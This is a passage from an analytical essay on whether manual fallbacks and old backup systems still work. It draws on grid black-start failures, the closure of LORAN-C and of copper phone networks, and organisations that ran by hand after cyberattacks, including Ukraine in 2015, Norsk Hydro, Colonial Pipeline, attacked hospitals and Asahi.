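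The storm could have been a shared cause, since an outdoor backup can fail in the same weather as the lines it is meant to restore. InDaily reports that extreme rain, lightning and wind damaged two other generators, owned by the energy company ENGIE. ENGIE later weatherproofed a transformer's terminal box to keep out moisture and changed the settings on a third generator.

The AER found that AEMO had broken five clauses of the electricity rules before the blackout and during the market suspension that followed. It found no specific breach in the restoration itself, even though the restart services, which were under contract and had passed tests, didn't work. This casts doubt on the view that rules can preserve manual fallback.

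### Texas, February 2021

The Texas grid never shut down completely, so its black-start units never had to restart it. But the freeze of February 2021 showed how many of them might have failed. For more than two days, ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, had an average of 34,000 megawatts of generating capacity out of service, nearly half the grid's record winter demand, according to FERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021).

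The frequency fell because there was too little generation. It stayed below 59.4 hertz for 4 minutes and 23 seconds, and after nine minutes at that level more generators would have begun disconnecting automatically. ERCOT's operators prevented a collapse by ordering local companies to cut off customers. At the worst point they had disconnected 20,000 megawatts of demand, which American City & County's *Federal report highlights Texas grid failures* describes as the largest manually controlled cut in US history. Including neighbouring grids, the cuts reached 23,418 megawatts. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days.

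The failure in Spain developed too fast for anyone to intervene. In Texas, control-room staff had a few minutes to act and used them well, which is good evidence that trained staff can still save a grid when a failure develops slowly enough.

If they had failed, restarting the grid would have been very difficult. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that nine of the 13 main black-start generators had problems at some point during the freeze. The official inquiry recommended a separate study of whether such units would be available in extreme cold, and federal and regional bodies later carried it out. Willie Phillips, then FERC's chairman, urged every other region to review the study, according to Daily Energy Insider's *FERC study looks at resources needed to recover from blackouts*.

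Freezing equipment and fuel problems caused about three-quarters of the unplanned generator outages during the storm, and probably most of the trouble with black-start units too. This was a common-mode failure, because the weather that pushed the grid towards a blackout also disabled the machines needed to recover from one. The 13 main black-start units gave Texas much less protection than 13 independent units would have, because many relied on the same gas supply and faced the same cold.

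A test on a mild day couldn't have revealed this weakness, because a unit that starts in October might still fail in February if water freezes in a pressure-sensing pipe or the gas pipeline loses pressure. Texas could test for some of these failures by running units on a cold night with their usual gas supply shut off, but operators would be reluctant to risk a unit when the grid needed it most.

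### Sorting the failures by cause

The evidence is strong enough to assign causes to some of these failures but not others.

| Failure | Most likely cause | Would a realistic test have found it? |
|---|---|---|
| Quarantine, South Australia | Procedure: staff used an untested switching sequence | Probably |
| Mintaro, South Australia | Equipment: electrical fault in a diesel generator | Perhaps not, since the station had passed a test that year |
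| Black-start units in Texas | Equipment and fuel: freezing and gas shortages | Only a test in severe cold |
| First black starts in Spain and Portugal | Unclear | Unclear |
| Collapse during Portugal's restart | Possibly skill or information: operators reconnected customers too fast | A good simulator exercise might have |

None of these failures clearly resulted from lost human skill. The best candidate is the collapse in Portugal after operators reconnected customers too fast, but cold-load pickup is hard to predict, so their estimate may have been reasonable but wrong.

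The failure at Quarantine probably came from a step that nobody had tested realistically. The same is true of the Texas failures if a realistic test has to include severe cold. Communications problems probably slowed the Iberian restart, but no failed start is clearly due to them alone.

This count may understate the importance of skill, because a faulty procedure is often hard to distinguish from a lack of skill. An engineer who had started Quarantine many times might have realised why the breaker tripped and switched to another sequence. An inquiry would still probably record the breaker and the sequence as the cause, because the station's logs contain evidence of both but no record of what an engineer could have known but didn't.

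The staff in these blackouts also worked for organisations that still had experienced people and regular training. Their performance is therefore little evidence of how well a workforce would do after twenty years of watching AI agents run a grid. The failures show that equipment and procedures can fail even when the crew is competent, and a less competent crew would have more trouble recovering.

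Investigators could separate these causes better by reproducing each failure in a simulator. They would give several other crews the same information and equipment faults as the real crew and see how many restarted the unit. If most succeeded, lack of skill would be a plausible explanation for the original failure, but if nearly all failed, the plan or the equipment would be a better explanation. Air accident investigators used a similar method after a jet landed on the Hudson River in 2009, when they had pilots in a simulator try to return to an airport.

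Operators could also learn more from ordinary tests if they published details of every attempt, including the weather, the notice given to staff, the switching sequence and the reason for any failure. A pass under easy conditions would then count for less than a pass at night with no warning. At present, a record showing only that a unit passed makes Quarantine in early 2016 look as reliable as a unit that has energised a real cranking path and started another station.

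### Restarting without a neighbour

All of these grids recovered. Failed starts and lost islands delayed restoration by hours rather than weeks, and a plan that tolerates such failures is working as intended. This counts against claims that modern grids are already nearly impossible to restart.

All the grids that collapsed had help from a neighbour that still had power. France and Morocco helped Spain, Spain helped Portugal, and Victoria helped South Australia. Texas has only small direct-current links to other grids, and it didn't collapse. ERCOT's chief executive said afterwards that a complete blackout could have lasted weeks or months. Nobody has tested that estimate, and he was defending the decision to cut off millions of people, but the condition of the black-start units makes a long outage plausible.

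Isolated grids are harder to restart, and their record is mixed. Puerto Rico, which has no connection to another grid, lost power across the island in April 2025 and restored power to nearly all customers within about two days. Cuba's grid collapsed in October 2024, collapsed again several times during the restart, and took about four days to recover. These restarts show that a grid can recover alone, though usually more slowly than Spain and Portugal did. The lack of a neighbouring grid was not the only problem, because both islands had old, poorly maintained power stations.

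Lost skill is a more likely cause in Venezuela, where a blackout in March 2019 lasted about a week in much of the country, far longer than the Iberian blackout. Several attempts to restore power failed. Thousands of skilled workers had left the state electricity company in the preceding years as the economy collapsed. The company had also neglected maintenance and was short of working backup stations, so it is impossible to say how much faster a fully staffed company would have restored power.

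Most large grids in Europe and North America have neighbours that could help after a local failure. Those neighbours could not help if a single cause, such as a faulty update to shared control software, brought down their grids too. If France had also lost power on 28 April 2025, Spain could not have energised Hernani ten minutes after the blackout. It would have had to rely on its own black-start units and perhaps on Morocco's much smaller grid.

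## What happens to old backup systems once they are no longer needed daily

France could help Spain quickly because its grid was running as usual, with staff on duty and parts in stock. A system that is no longer used every day lacks these advantages. Many independent backups are former main systems that cost money and earn little once something better replaces them in daily use. The United States closed one such system, a radio navigation network, in 2010, and Britain and the United States are now closing their copper telephone networks. Regulators and armed forces have kept or revived a few other old systems, usually in a smaller form.

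### Why owners close them

A radio mast or a telephone exchange costs about the same to run however many people use it, so the cost per user rises as people leave:

cost per user = fixed cost ÷ number of users + cost of serving one user

Suppose a network has fixed costs of £100 million a year and each user adds £20. The cost per user is £30 with ten million users and £220 with half a million. If the owner raises prices to cover this, more users leave. Manufacturers then stop making parts, technicians retire or retrain, and the system breaks down more often, which gives the owner a good reason to close it.

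The need for a backup can grow while its use falls, so the number of users is a poor guide to its value. When a household switches from a copper phone line to a digital one, the copper network loses a user, but that household may now need another way to call an ambulance in a power cut. An owner who counts only paying customers will miss this need. The same can happen when a power company closes an old generating station that a restart plan relied on.

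### How LORAN-C worked

LORAN-C (from "long range navigation") was a chain of radio stations on the ground, which the US Coast Guard ran from 1957. A receiver on a ship measured the tiny difference between the arrival times of pulses from two stations. After correcting for any planned delay between the pulses, it could calculate how much further away one station was:

difference in distance = speed of radio waves × difference in time

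Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a microsecond, so a difference of 100 microseconds meant one station was 30 km further away. This placed the ship somewhere on a known curve. A second pair of stations gave another curve, and the ship was where the two crossed.

GPS receivers also use arrival times, but their signals come from satellites about 20,000 km up and are weaker than the background radio noise when they arrive. A cheap transmitter can drown them out (jamming) or imitate them (spoofing). *The End of an Era* (2010), an article in the measurement journal *NCSLI Measure*, describes LORAN's signal as nearly impossible to jam because some transmitters used more than a megawatt. LORAN stations used ground-based power and stood on guarded sites, while GPS satellites rely on solar panels, so few causes could have disabled both systems.

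However, LORAN-C could be wrong by about 460 metres, compared with a few metres for GPS, and it never covered the southern hemisphere.

### The decision to close it in 2010

In May 2009, President Obama gave LORAN-C as an example of government waste, calling it an obsolete technology that hardly anyone still used. That October, Congress allowed the Coast Guard to close it if the Coast Guard certified that closure wouldn't harm safety at sea and the Department of Homeland Security certified that nobody needed the equipment as a backup for GPS. Both did. The Coast Guard switched off 19 of its 24 stations on 8 February 2010 and the rest later that year.

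The U.S. Coast Guard's *Terminate Long Range Aids to Navigation (Loran-C) Signal* (2010) justified the shutdown by arguing that LORAN-C was not designed as a backup for GPS. That was true but irrelevant, since LORAN-C was two decades older than the first GPS satellite and could still have served as a backup. The document also argued, more reasonably, that ships, aircraft and other transport had enough alternatives.

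Officials' case for closing LORAN-C was weakest on timing. Telephone networks, power grids and banks use GPS as a clock, and LORAN's stations, which had atomic clocks, could also provide the time. Homeland Security was still studying whether critical infrastructure needed a single national backup for GPS timing, but officials saw no need to keep LORAN-C running in the meantime. If the study had found that a backup was needed, the country would have had to rebuild the system it had just closed.

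In 2006, an expert panel led by Bradford Parkinson, one of the main designers of GPS, had already unanimously recommended that the government finish eLoran, an improved version of LORAN, and keep it as a backup for 20 years. According to NCSLI Measure, running LORAN cost less than $40 million a year, about a fifth of the cost of launching one GPS satellite. Closing it has therefore saved at most about $640 million in 16 years, not counting the cost of dismantling the stations or of upgrading them if they had stayed.

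LORAN-C probably protected fairly few people when it closed, because manufacturers had largely stopped making receivers. Telecommunications companies had once used thousands of them to synchronize their networks. Manufacturers wouldn't build eLoran receivers until the government committed to the system, but without receivers it was hard to show that the system was worth committing to. The more serious loss was the working sites, which the government could have upgraded.

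In April 2010, contractors used explosives to bring down the 411-metre Loran-C mast at Port Clarence, Alaska, 11 weeks after the station went off air. In December 2014, a new law temporarily stopped the Coast Guard from dismantling the remaining Loran-C infrastructure, according to a government summary, *LORAN-C Infrastructure & E-LORAN*. A 2018 law told the Department of Transportation to set up a land-based backup for GPS timing within two years if Congress provided the money, but the deadline passed without a backup in place.

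### What has happened to GPS since

GPS interference has become far more common. Kassas reports in *GPS Jamming Can Be Solved With Existing Satcom Signals* that incidents affecting civil aircraft rose by about 500% between January and August 2024. Maritime authorities reported hundreds of affected ships a day, and people have publicly linked several groundings and collisions to interference. A team led by Todd Humphreys at the University of Texas traced scores of disruptions since 2019 to a group of Russian satellites, according to the Hindustan Times' *Alternatives to GPS are around the corner*. Interference from space could affect a whole continent.

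Most of this happened near wars in Europe and the Middle East, where American LORAN stations wouldn't have helped. Even RNTF's *GPS Backup at Home* (2026), a column by the head of a group that campaigns for land-based backups, concedes that interference is not yet a huge problem inside the United States. Interference disrupted GPS around Denver for more than a day in January 2022 and around Dallas that October, but air traffic controllers still had radar and pilots had radio beacons. So far, the officials of 2010 have been mostly right about transport.

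Timing is less reassuring. In January 2016, an error during the retirement of an old satellite put the time signal from some GPS satellites out by about 13 microseconds for around 12 hours. Many mobile networks need clocks that agree to within about 1.5 microseconds. The Coast Guard's suggested backup was a good local clock, and how long one lasts is easy to estimate:

time until the clock is too inaccurate = allowed error ÷ rate of drift

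A clock that drifts by one part in 10¹¹ would be off by 1.5 microseconds after about 42 hours. An atomic clock that drifts by one part in 10¹³ would take almost six months to be off by that much. Temperature changes and ageing usually make the real times shorter. Either clock could have kept time through the 2016 GPS error, but only if the equipment noticed that GPS was wrong and stopped following it. A second radio signal would help the equipment notice, because it could compare the two signals.

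### Where eLoran stands in 2026

China, Russia, South Korea and Saudi Arabia still run LORAN systems, according to Inside GNSS's *eLoran Surging as Protection for GNSS and Users* (2026). Britain, which ended its eLoran trial service in 2015, is leading the revival in the West. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *eLoran Programme* (2025), a notice to possible suppliers, lists targets of a first service by the start of 2028 and a full one by 2030, without firmly committing to either date.

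In November 2025, the UK government's *Landmark government investment to safeguard the essential signals we all rely on* announced £71 million to begin work on eLoran and put the cost of losing satellite navigation for 24 hours at £1.4 billion. Preventing about 5% of the loss from one such day would cover the £71 million, but the full system will cost more, and users would also have to buy receivers.

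Progress since then looks slow. That November, McDonald told the industry only that the government had engaged companies on a future eLoran capability (*Science Minister speech at Royal Institute of Navigation*, 2026). The timing problem may be solved sooner, because he expects a network of national timing centres to start operating in 2027. A separate military programme aims for a deployable navigation system by April 2028 (UK government, *UK armed forces better protected with new jamming proof navigation tech*, 2026).

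The United States has no comparable civilian programme. Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *Conservative Groups Push For Ground-Based Navigation Tech*, reports that in November campaigners were still pressing the administration to support one. If Britain keeps to its 2025 schedule, its first eLoran service will come more than four years after it announced a plan for one. The United States would start from about the same point, with fewer stations than it had in 2010.

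### Copper telephone lines

A traditional telephone gets its electricity through the copper line, from batteries and generators at the exchange, so it works in a power cut for as long as the exchange does. A digital phone plugs into a router, which stops when the mains fails unless it has its own battery.

Britain's analogue phone network is due to close on 31 January 2027. BT postponed the closure from December 2025 to protect people with telecare, the alarms that elderly and disabled people use to call for help, according to Silicon UK's *BT Extends Deadline For PSTN Switch To Digital Landlines*. About 15 million lines have already switched. ISPreview's *Openreach Warn 1.5 million UK Analogue Phone Lines Yet to Make Digital Switch* (2026) reports that 1.5 million had yet to switch by the end of July 2026, including about 350,000 at business premises. Openreach, the BT company that runs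 the lines, doubled the basic wholesale rental in three steps during 2026 to speed up the switch. The copper wires will stay in the ground for years, and some will carry digital services, but they will no longer power the phone.

The closure has already exposed uses that the phone companies had not fully prepared for. In late 2023, the government reported serious incidents in which telecare alarms failed when people tried to use them after switching. Companies paused compulsory switches and signed a charter to protect telecare users. Households that miss the 2027 deadline will get a temporary service for emergency calls, but businesses won't. Business lines may serve lift phones, fire alarms or payment terminals, and ISPreview notes that some owners may have forgotten they exist. The Department of Health and Social Care published its guidance for housing providers, *Telecare and the digital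 switchover* (2026), less than four months before the deadline.

Vulnerable customers get a free battery that lasts an hour or more. Torcuil Crichton, the MP for the Western Isles, told Parliament that this was "simply not adequate" because storms there often cut electricity, internet and mobile signal together, according to IBTimes UK's *Rural Residents Fear Landline Switchover Could Cut Off Emergency Calls*. His concern is reasonable, since almost 4,000 British homes had no electricity for more than a week after Storm Arwen in November 2021. The copper line was valuable in such storms because it didn't rely on the home's power supply, whereas one fallen cable may cut power to both a router and a nearby mobile mast.

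But fewer and fewer homes had this protection even before the switch, because many had replaced their corded phones with cordless ones, which need mains electricity, or had given up their landline.

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) voted unanimously in March 2026 to make it easier to close copper networks. According to ISE Magazine's *FCC Adopts Rules to Accelerate Shift From Copper to Next-Gen Networks* (2026), the order removes several filing requirements and overrides state and local laws that slow closures, but keeps safeguards for 911 calls. Commissioner Anna Gomez warned that gaps in service would do the most harm in rural, remote, tribal and low-income communities, according to Telecompetitor's *FCC reaches deregulation compromise to hasten IP transition*. An FCC rule that required phone companies to offer home customers a 24-hour battery, at the customer's expense, expired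 in September 2025.

### Backups that people kept or brought back

The Federal Aviation Administration faced a similar decision about its VOR stations, radio beacons that tell pilots their direction from the station. In 2011, it estimated that running 967 of them cost more than $110 million a year and that replacing them all would cost over $1 billion. Most were past their planned lifespan. But GPS could fail over a wide area while hundreds of aircraft were flying in cloud, so the agency decided to keep about 590 stations and extend the range at which pilots could rely on them.

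The agency designed this smaller network so that, if GPS fails, an aircraft at least 5,000 feet above the ground should be able to find its way by VOR to a suitable airport within 100 nautical miles. The agency could then work out which beacons it needed and close the rest. Most airliners still carried VOR receivers, which gave VOR an advantage over LORAN-C. However, the navigation errors in NASA's 747 experiment suggest that pilots still need practice.

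By 2006, the US Navy had stopped teaching officers to find their position from the sun and stars. It resumed the training for ships' navigators in 2011 and at the Naval Academy in 2015, because of worries that an enemy could disrupt GPS. The Academy reportedly had help from the US Merchant Marine Academy, which had never stopped teaching the subject, and restoring the training would have taken longer without such help.

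A sextant costs perhaps a few hundred to a few thousand dollars and needs no electricity, but its fixes are accurate only to a mile or two and it is useless under thick cloud. The Academy's first classes lasted about three hours, long enough to introduce the method but not to keep anyone competent for years. The Navy is also developing a receiver that reads the stars automatically, according to The Vanguard USA's *GAO finds Pentagon GPS backup efforts fragmented*. The receiver would remove the need for practice but make the ship depend on another piece of electronics.

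US policy on manual grid controls has mostly produced research. After hackers cut power to parts of Ukraine in December 2015, crews restored it within six hours by operating old equipment by hand. *Utilities Look Back To The Future For Hands-On Cyberdefense* (Behr and Sobczak, 2016), an E&E News story, describes the debate that followed. Three security experts wanted power companies to protect the most important parts of the grid with people and with controls that nobody can reprogram. A senator's bill would have given national laboratories $11.5 million to test "analog and nondigital" controls and report back in two years.

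Marty Edwards, who led the government's team for industrial cyberattacks, thought manual control was practical for a small region but much harder for a company spread over several states. Cris Thomas, a security strategist, called it "a step backward" and preferred better software. Congress passed a version of the bill in December 2019 as part of a defence law. The task force that followed is best known for cataloguing weaknesses in digital control systems, which is useful but doesn't stop companies from removing their last hand-operated switches.

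### The case for closing old systems

Old equipment also fails when copper corrodes, thieves steal it, or storms bring down the lines. The communications regulator Ofcom reported about 45% more significant faults on Britain's analogue network in 2024 than in the year before. If nobody tests an old backup, people can also wrongly assume that it will work.

Upkeep also uses money that could pay for better protection. Carr (2026), in *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr*, cites one US company that spends about $6 billion a year maintaining copper lines for a shrinking number of customers. A router and fibre terminal might use 12 watts between them, or about 288 watt-hours a day. If a battery of that size costs $250, one year of that spending would buy 24 million of them. A home with fibre and such a battery could be better protected than one with an ageing copper line, because the fibre needs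 no electricity between the exchange and the home.

This is a good argument for closing the copper network once customers have the batteries. But the savings go to the phone companies, which will probably spend most of them on faster networks. The government likewise saved up to $40 million a year after LORAN-C closed, but it didn't build a replacement. Closing an old backup to pay for a better one makes sense only if somebody has a duty and a budget to provide it.

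### How to tell what a closure removes

An owner should first list everything the old system does, including jobs that nobody pays for, and then find out what could disable both the main system and any replacement for the old backup.

| What the old system did | What people would use instead | What could leave them with nothing |
|---|---|---|
| LORAN-C: navigation for ships near land | Radar and landmarks | Few likely causes |
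| LORAN-C: time for mobile networks | Local clocks | A GPS outage longer than the clocks can cover |
| Copper line: emergency calls | Digital or mobile phone | A power cut longer than the batteries last |
| Copper line: telecare alarm | Digital alarm | A long power cut, or an alarm that nobody tested after the switch |

Turning the old system off for a day reveals people who use it daily, including those with forgotten lift phones. It doesn't reveal the backup's value, which appears only when the main system is unavailable too:

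protection removed = harm with both systems off − harm with only the main system off

The phone companies could measure how much protection the switch removes by running a test with volunteers in a few remote villages. Before the switch, engineers would turn off the mains electricity to homes and mobile masts for 24 hours, with paramedics nearby, and then ask every household to try a call. They would repeat the test after the switch. If 80 of 100 homes could call in the first test and only 30 in the second, the switch would have removed protection from about 50 homes. If most homes had only cordless phones, the two results might be almost the same.

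McDonald says Britain has run a national exercise on losing satellite timing, and independent testers have checked how jamming affects receivers in critical infrastructure. Officials could use the results to decide which services need eLoran and which need only a better clock.

The hypothetical water utility could run a similar test before contractors remove its old control panel. It would switch off the AI agents and have the crew run the plant for one shift with the panel and then one without it. If the crew needed the panel to keep the water safe, the utility should keep it or install an independent replacement before removing it. If they managed just as well without it, the utility could scrap the panel and spend the money on something the crew needed.

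## How organisations have coped when forced back to manual work

Many organisations have kept working after losing their automation to a cyberattack. Unlike a crew running a plant by hand for one test shift, they could not be sure when the automation would return. Their experience is encouraging evidence that people can work by hand for days or weeks. It is much weaker evidence about staff who have only ever worked with automation, because many of those who coped had learned the manual method first.

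### Ukraine, December 2015

On 23 December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity distributors. They had broken into the companies' networks months earlier. At about 3:30 p.m., operators saw cursors moving across their screens under someone else's control as the hackers used the ordinary control software to open circuit breakers at dozens of substations.

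The hackers also tried to stop the companies from recovering quickly. According to CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, which relies on interviews with staff, the hackers wiped computers and scheduled backup power supplies to switch off. They also corrupted the devices that pass commands to substation equipment, so operators couldn't have closed the breakers remotely even from a repaired control room. E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), from the North American power industry's information-sharing centre, adds that thousands of fake calls blocked one company's customer phone line.

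After the attack on Ukraine's power grid, crews drove to the substations, switched them from automatic to manual and closed the breakers by hand. All the customers had power again within three to six hours, according to *Confirmation of a Coordinated Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid*, by the cybersecurity training organisation SANS. One of the power companies, Kyivoblenergo, lost 30 substations and reconnected all its customers by 6:56 p.m.

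Restoring power after the Ukrainian hack was much easier than a black start. The hackers had attacked local distribution, so crews were reconnecting customers to a grid that still had power. The breakers still worked, and the substations had kept their Soviet-era manual controls. Suzanne Spaulding, then a senior US homeland security official, said in a blog interview quoted by E&E News that the people who restored the power "knew where to go". *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* (Sobczak and Behr, 2016) reports unusually mild temperatures that day, which also helped, and says that hospitals and other critical services routinely kept generators.

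Restoring the automation took far longer. According to CISA, all three companies were still running under constraints two months after the attack. Lee and Conway say in *Ten Years After Ukraine’s Power Grid Cyberattack* that the companies went without automation for almost a year. Lee runs a firm that sells security for industrial control systems, so he has an interest in stressing the damage, but the other accounts also describe months of manual work. Running 50 substations manually, with one person at each around the clock, would take about 210 staff working 40 hours a week, though the companies may have staffed only the most important sites.

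SANS warned that more heavily automated utilities might be unable to bring back much of their network by hand. Lee and Conway likewise credit the quick recovery largely to operators who still knew how to run the grid by hand. Both men also helped to write the E-ISAC analysis, so the agreement among these sources isn't independent. The warning is also a judgement, since nobody has compared how a more automated utility would do after the same attack. But a rough calculation makes it plausible:

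restoration time ≈ substations × hours per substation ÷ crews

If each substation takes an hour, including the drive, ten crews can reconnect 30 substations in three hours. A utility that had cut its crews to two would need 15 hours. With 300 substations, those two crews would need more than six days, even if they knew what to do. The attackers are not limited by staff numbers in the same way. According to Lee and Conway, 20 hackers needed 45 minutes in 2015 to do by hand what their software could do in 45 seconds a year later.

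The Ukrainian companies had enough automation to open many breakers remotely, and E-ISAC thinks this is partly what made them attractive targets. So a utility can have remote control and still keep this kind of fallback, but it also needs a way to disconnect the automation. CISA advises operators to plan for a control system that actively works against safe operation, a case that drills for ordinary breakdowns might leave out.

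### Norsk Hydro, March 2019

Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company, lost access to most of its computers in March 2019 because of ransomware, which encrypts files so that criminals can demand payment for the key. The company isolated its network and switched to manual methods. Staff took old manuals out of filing cabinets, and some retired employees came back to help.

The plants coped very differently. Later that week, the Norwegian smelters were operating partly by hand and the sheet-rolling business was working mostly as normal, according to Insurance Journal (2019). Extruded Solutions, which shapes aluminium into parts for carmakers and builders, was running at only 50% of capacity.

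The difference probably depended on how much the work changed from one order to the next. A smelter makes much the same metal every day. An extrusion plant pushes hot aluminium through a die, a steel tool with a shaped opening, and Hydro had more than 50,000 dies. Staff relied on software to know which one to use. BloombergQuint's *How to Survive a Ransomware Attack Without Paying The Ransom* describes a plant where technicians didn't know what to make because they couldn't see the orders. Employees asked customers to resend their orders by text or to personal email accounts, then printed them using old computers from storage.

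A long-serving sales manager at a Belgian Hydro plant happened to print the entire order book hours before the company discovered the cyber attack. The printout became the basis of a complete manual system, according to Hydro's *Employees find creative solutions in response to cyber attack*. Other plants could make metal but not necessarily deliver it. A rival manufacturer told Argus Media that Hydro couldn't ship because it didn't have customers' order numbers and addresses.

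The executive in charge of Extruded Solutions said its output was later "very close" to normal. Hydro says its other businesses also had nearly normal output, though manual work took a lot of labour. Both accounts come from the company, which doesn't say in them how many of the people who found solutions had worked there before the software. But the shortage of orders suggests that a fallback can fail for lack of information even when nobody has lost any skill. The hypothetical water utility could reduce that risk cheaply by printing its valve positions, chemical stocks and planned repairs every morning.

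### Colonial Pipeline, May 2021

Colonial Pipeline carries about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast through 5,500 miles of pipe. On 7 May 2021, it found ransomware on its business computers and shut the pipeline down in case the attackers had also reached the controls. Investigators had found no evidence of this when Joseph Blount, the chief executive, testified under oath a month later (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Threats to Critical Infrastructure*, 2022).

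Senator Josh Hawley asked whether Colonial could run the pipeline manually. Blount replied that it had run small portions by hand to ease the fuel shortage. His operations team had considered running the whole system that way but decided that repairing the critical computers would be quicker. He said many of the people who once ran the pipeline manually "are retiring or they are gone", and that Colonial was fortunate to still have the last of that generation, who had made the limited manual operation possible.

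This is unusually direct evidence that a company's manual fallback depended on a few older workers. But Blount didn't say how many remained or how much fuel they moved. His answer also doesn't prove that lost skill prevented wider manual operation. The pipeline restarted five days after the shutdown, so repairing the computers may have been the better choice even with a full manual crew. The missing workers would have mattered far more if the repairs had taken weeks.

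Manual skills helped Colonial restart the pipeline. The company kept the line under pressure so that it could restart quickly, and field staff read the gauges by eye. Workers also drove more than 29,000 miles checking the pipe for physical damage. Even so, nearly 16,000 petrol stations ran out of fuel, according to Hawley.

In 2022, the federal pipeline regulator proposed fining Colonial almost $1 million. It alleged that the company had not planned adequately for a manual shutdown and restart, and that this had contributed to the disruption. Blount had told the senators that Colonial would look at the capability in future.

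### Hospitals on paper

Researchers can measure harm better in hospitals, because insurance and medical records show what happened to patients. Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay of the University of Minnesota matched ransomware attacks on US hospitals with claims to Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for people over 65. They reported in 2023 that patient numbers fell by 17 to 25% in the first week of an attack and recovered within about three weeks. Among patients already in hospital when an attack began, the death rate rose from roughly three in 100 to four in 100.

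That is a serious effect, but paper records can't explain all of it, because an attack may also disable laboratories, scanners and telephones. Ordinary computer failures come a little closer to showing the effect of paper alone. Ethan Larsen and colleagues found that laboratory results took about 62% longer than usual when a hospital's electronic records were down. In a separate study, they examined 76 safety reports about such failures. In nearly half the cases, staff either had no procedure for working without the system or didn't follow the one they had.

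Hospitals also cope by sending patients elsewhere, which a city's only water utility couldn't do with its customers. When ransomware disrupted Scripps Health in San Diego for about four weeks in 2021, Christian Dameff and colleagues studied two nearby emergency departments that weren't attacked. The median wait there rose from 21 to 31 minutes, and the number of confirmed strokes rose from 22 in the four weeks before the attack to 47 during it. Measuring only the attacked hospitals would therefore miss some of the delay.

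Many younger clinicians have little or no experience with paper records. The share of US hospitals with a basic electronic record system rose from about 9% in 2008 to 84% in 2015, so a nurse who qualified in 2018 may never have kept a patient's chart by hand. Staff at attacked hospitals have described older colleagues teaching younger ones how to do it, which suggests that the younger ones lacked the skill. But the Minnesota study can't be used to estimate how many deaths resulted from inexperience, because insurance claims don't record who had used paper before.

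Staff who have experience with paper records still lose the computer's safety checks. Electronic systems warn about allergies and dangerous doses, and scanners check that a drug is for the right patient. Without these checks, even a nurse who spent ten years using paper charts may miss an error that the computer would have caught. The University of Vermont Medical Center lost its electronic records for about a month in 2020. Its cancer nurses reportedly had to reconstruct chemotherapy plans from memory, and at first the hospital could treat only about a quarter of its usual chemotherapy patients.

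### Asahi, 2025

In a case similar to Norsk Hydro's, ransomware stopped the Japanese brewer Asahi's domestic ordering and shipping systems on 29 September 2025. The attack did not damage the brewing equipment, but most of Asahi's factories in Japan stopped because the company couldn't process orders. All six breweries restarted within days, and staff took orders by telephone and fax and wrote them out by hand.

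Asahi reported that its October beer sales in Japan were still more than 90% of the previous year's, while soft-drink sales were only about 60%. Prioritising its best-selling products, above all Super Dry beer, had made the manual work simpler. Electronic ordering resumed in early December, and the company expected deliveries to return to normal by February 2026.

Asahi's fallback also depended on its customers. Many Japanese bars and shops still had fax machines and were used to ordering by telephone. A company whose customers relied on their own software to place every order would have had more trouble, even if its staff were good at paperwork.

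### What another month would have strained

The last column of the table is an estimate, because most of these organisations recovered before their manual methods reached their limit.

| Case | Output kept | Duration | Who supplied the skill | What another month would probably have strained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | Power back for all customers within 6 hours | Automation out for months | Field crews who knew the substations | Staffing, and the response to new faults |
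| Norsk Hydro, 2019 | About 50% in extrusion that week; near normal elsewhere | Weeks | Plant and sales staff, and some retired employees | Tired staff, billing and unusual orders |
| Colonial, 2021 | Small portions of the pipeline | 5 days | The last workers who had run it by hand | Fuel supply, with too few veterans for the whole line |
| Attacked US hospitals | About 75–83% of patient numbers in the first week | Often several weeks | Partly older nurses and doctors | Chart backlogs, delayed treatment and neighbouring hospitals |
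| Asahi, 2025 | October sales: over 90% for beer, about 60% for soft drinks | About 2 months without electronic orders | Staff using telephone and fax | Less popular products and the backlog of accounts |

Colonial was probably the only organisation that would have run short of people who could operate the equipment before it ran short of anything else. Elsewhere, paperwork and tired staff look like bigger problems. A month after the attack, Colonial still had seven financial systems to restore, although fuel had been flowing for weeks. An organisation can postpone invoices for a while, but eventually it has to pay its suppliers and staff.

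### Why the published cases may mislead

Published accounts may overstate how often manual fallback works, because organisations that recover have good reasons to publish what happened, while those that fail to recover may face lawsuits or go out of business. Suppose 100 organisations lose their automation and 40 cope well by hand. If half of those 40 publish an account but only a tenth of the other 60 do, readers will see 20 successes and six failures, and manual fallback will appear to work 77% of the time instead of 40%.

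Jaguar Land Rover did not keep its plants running manually after a cyberattack. The carmaker stopped production at the start of September 2025 and didn't begin a phased restart until 8 October. Workers presumably still knew how to fit a door or an engine, but a modern car plant depends on computers to deliver thousands of parts in the right order. People using paper records could not have done this at anything like the normal speed.

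Published accounts can also make manual fallback look worse than it is, because newspapers don't report it when a control system fails for 20 minutes and the operators take over smoothly. Such routine successes may be far more common than the famous cases, so it is hard to say whether published accounts make manual fallback look better or worse overall. They probably make it look better for long outages, because these are too disruptive to go unnoticed but the organisation decides how much to reveal.

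The age of the staff is a more serious problem in using these cases to predict the future. Once the workers who learned the manual method have retired, a plant that coped well with one attack could cope badly with another 15 years later, even with the same equipment and procedures.

### Evidence that would correct for this

Regulators could require utilities and hospitals to report every loss of automation that lasts more than an hour, even if customers didn't notice. Each report would include the share of normal output maintained after an hour, a day and a week, the number of people this took, and how many of them had done the job by hand before it was automated. With a few hundred reports, researchers could see whether organisations with fewer people who had that experience did worse.

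They would also need to record each plant's equipment, because plants with older staff often have older machines that are easier to run by hand. Ukraine had both, so we can't tell from its quick recovery how much each contributed. The most useful comparison would be between sites with the same equipment but different shares of long-serving staff.

Hospitals could run a better test without waiting for an attack, because they already take their record systems offline for planned upgrades, on dates unrelated to how well staff can cope. During these upgrades, researchers could randomly assign nurses who have worked with paper records to some wards and not others, then compare delays and the errors pharmacists later find in the charts. Planned upgrades usually last only a few hours, so studying longer outages would need a second trial that keeps a few low-risk clinics on paper for a month, with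 the electronic system ready in case of an emergency.

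## What is different when AI agents run the operations

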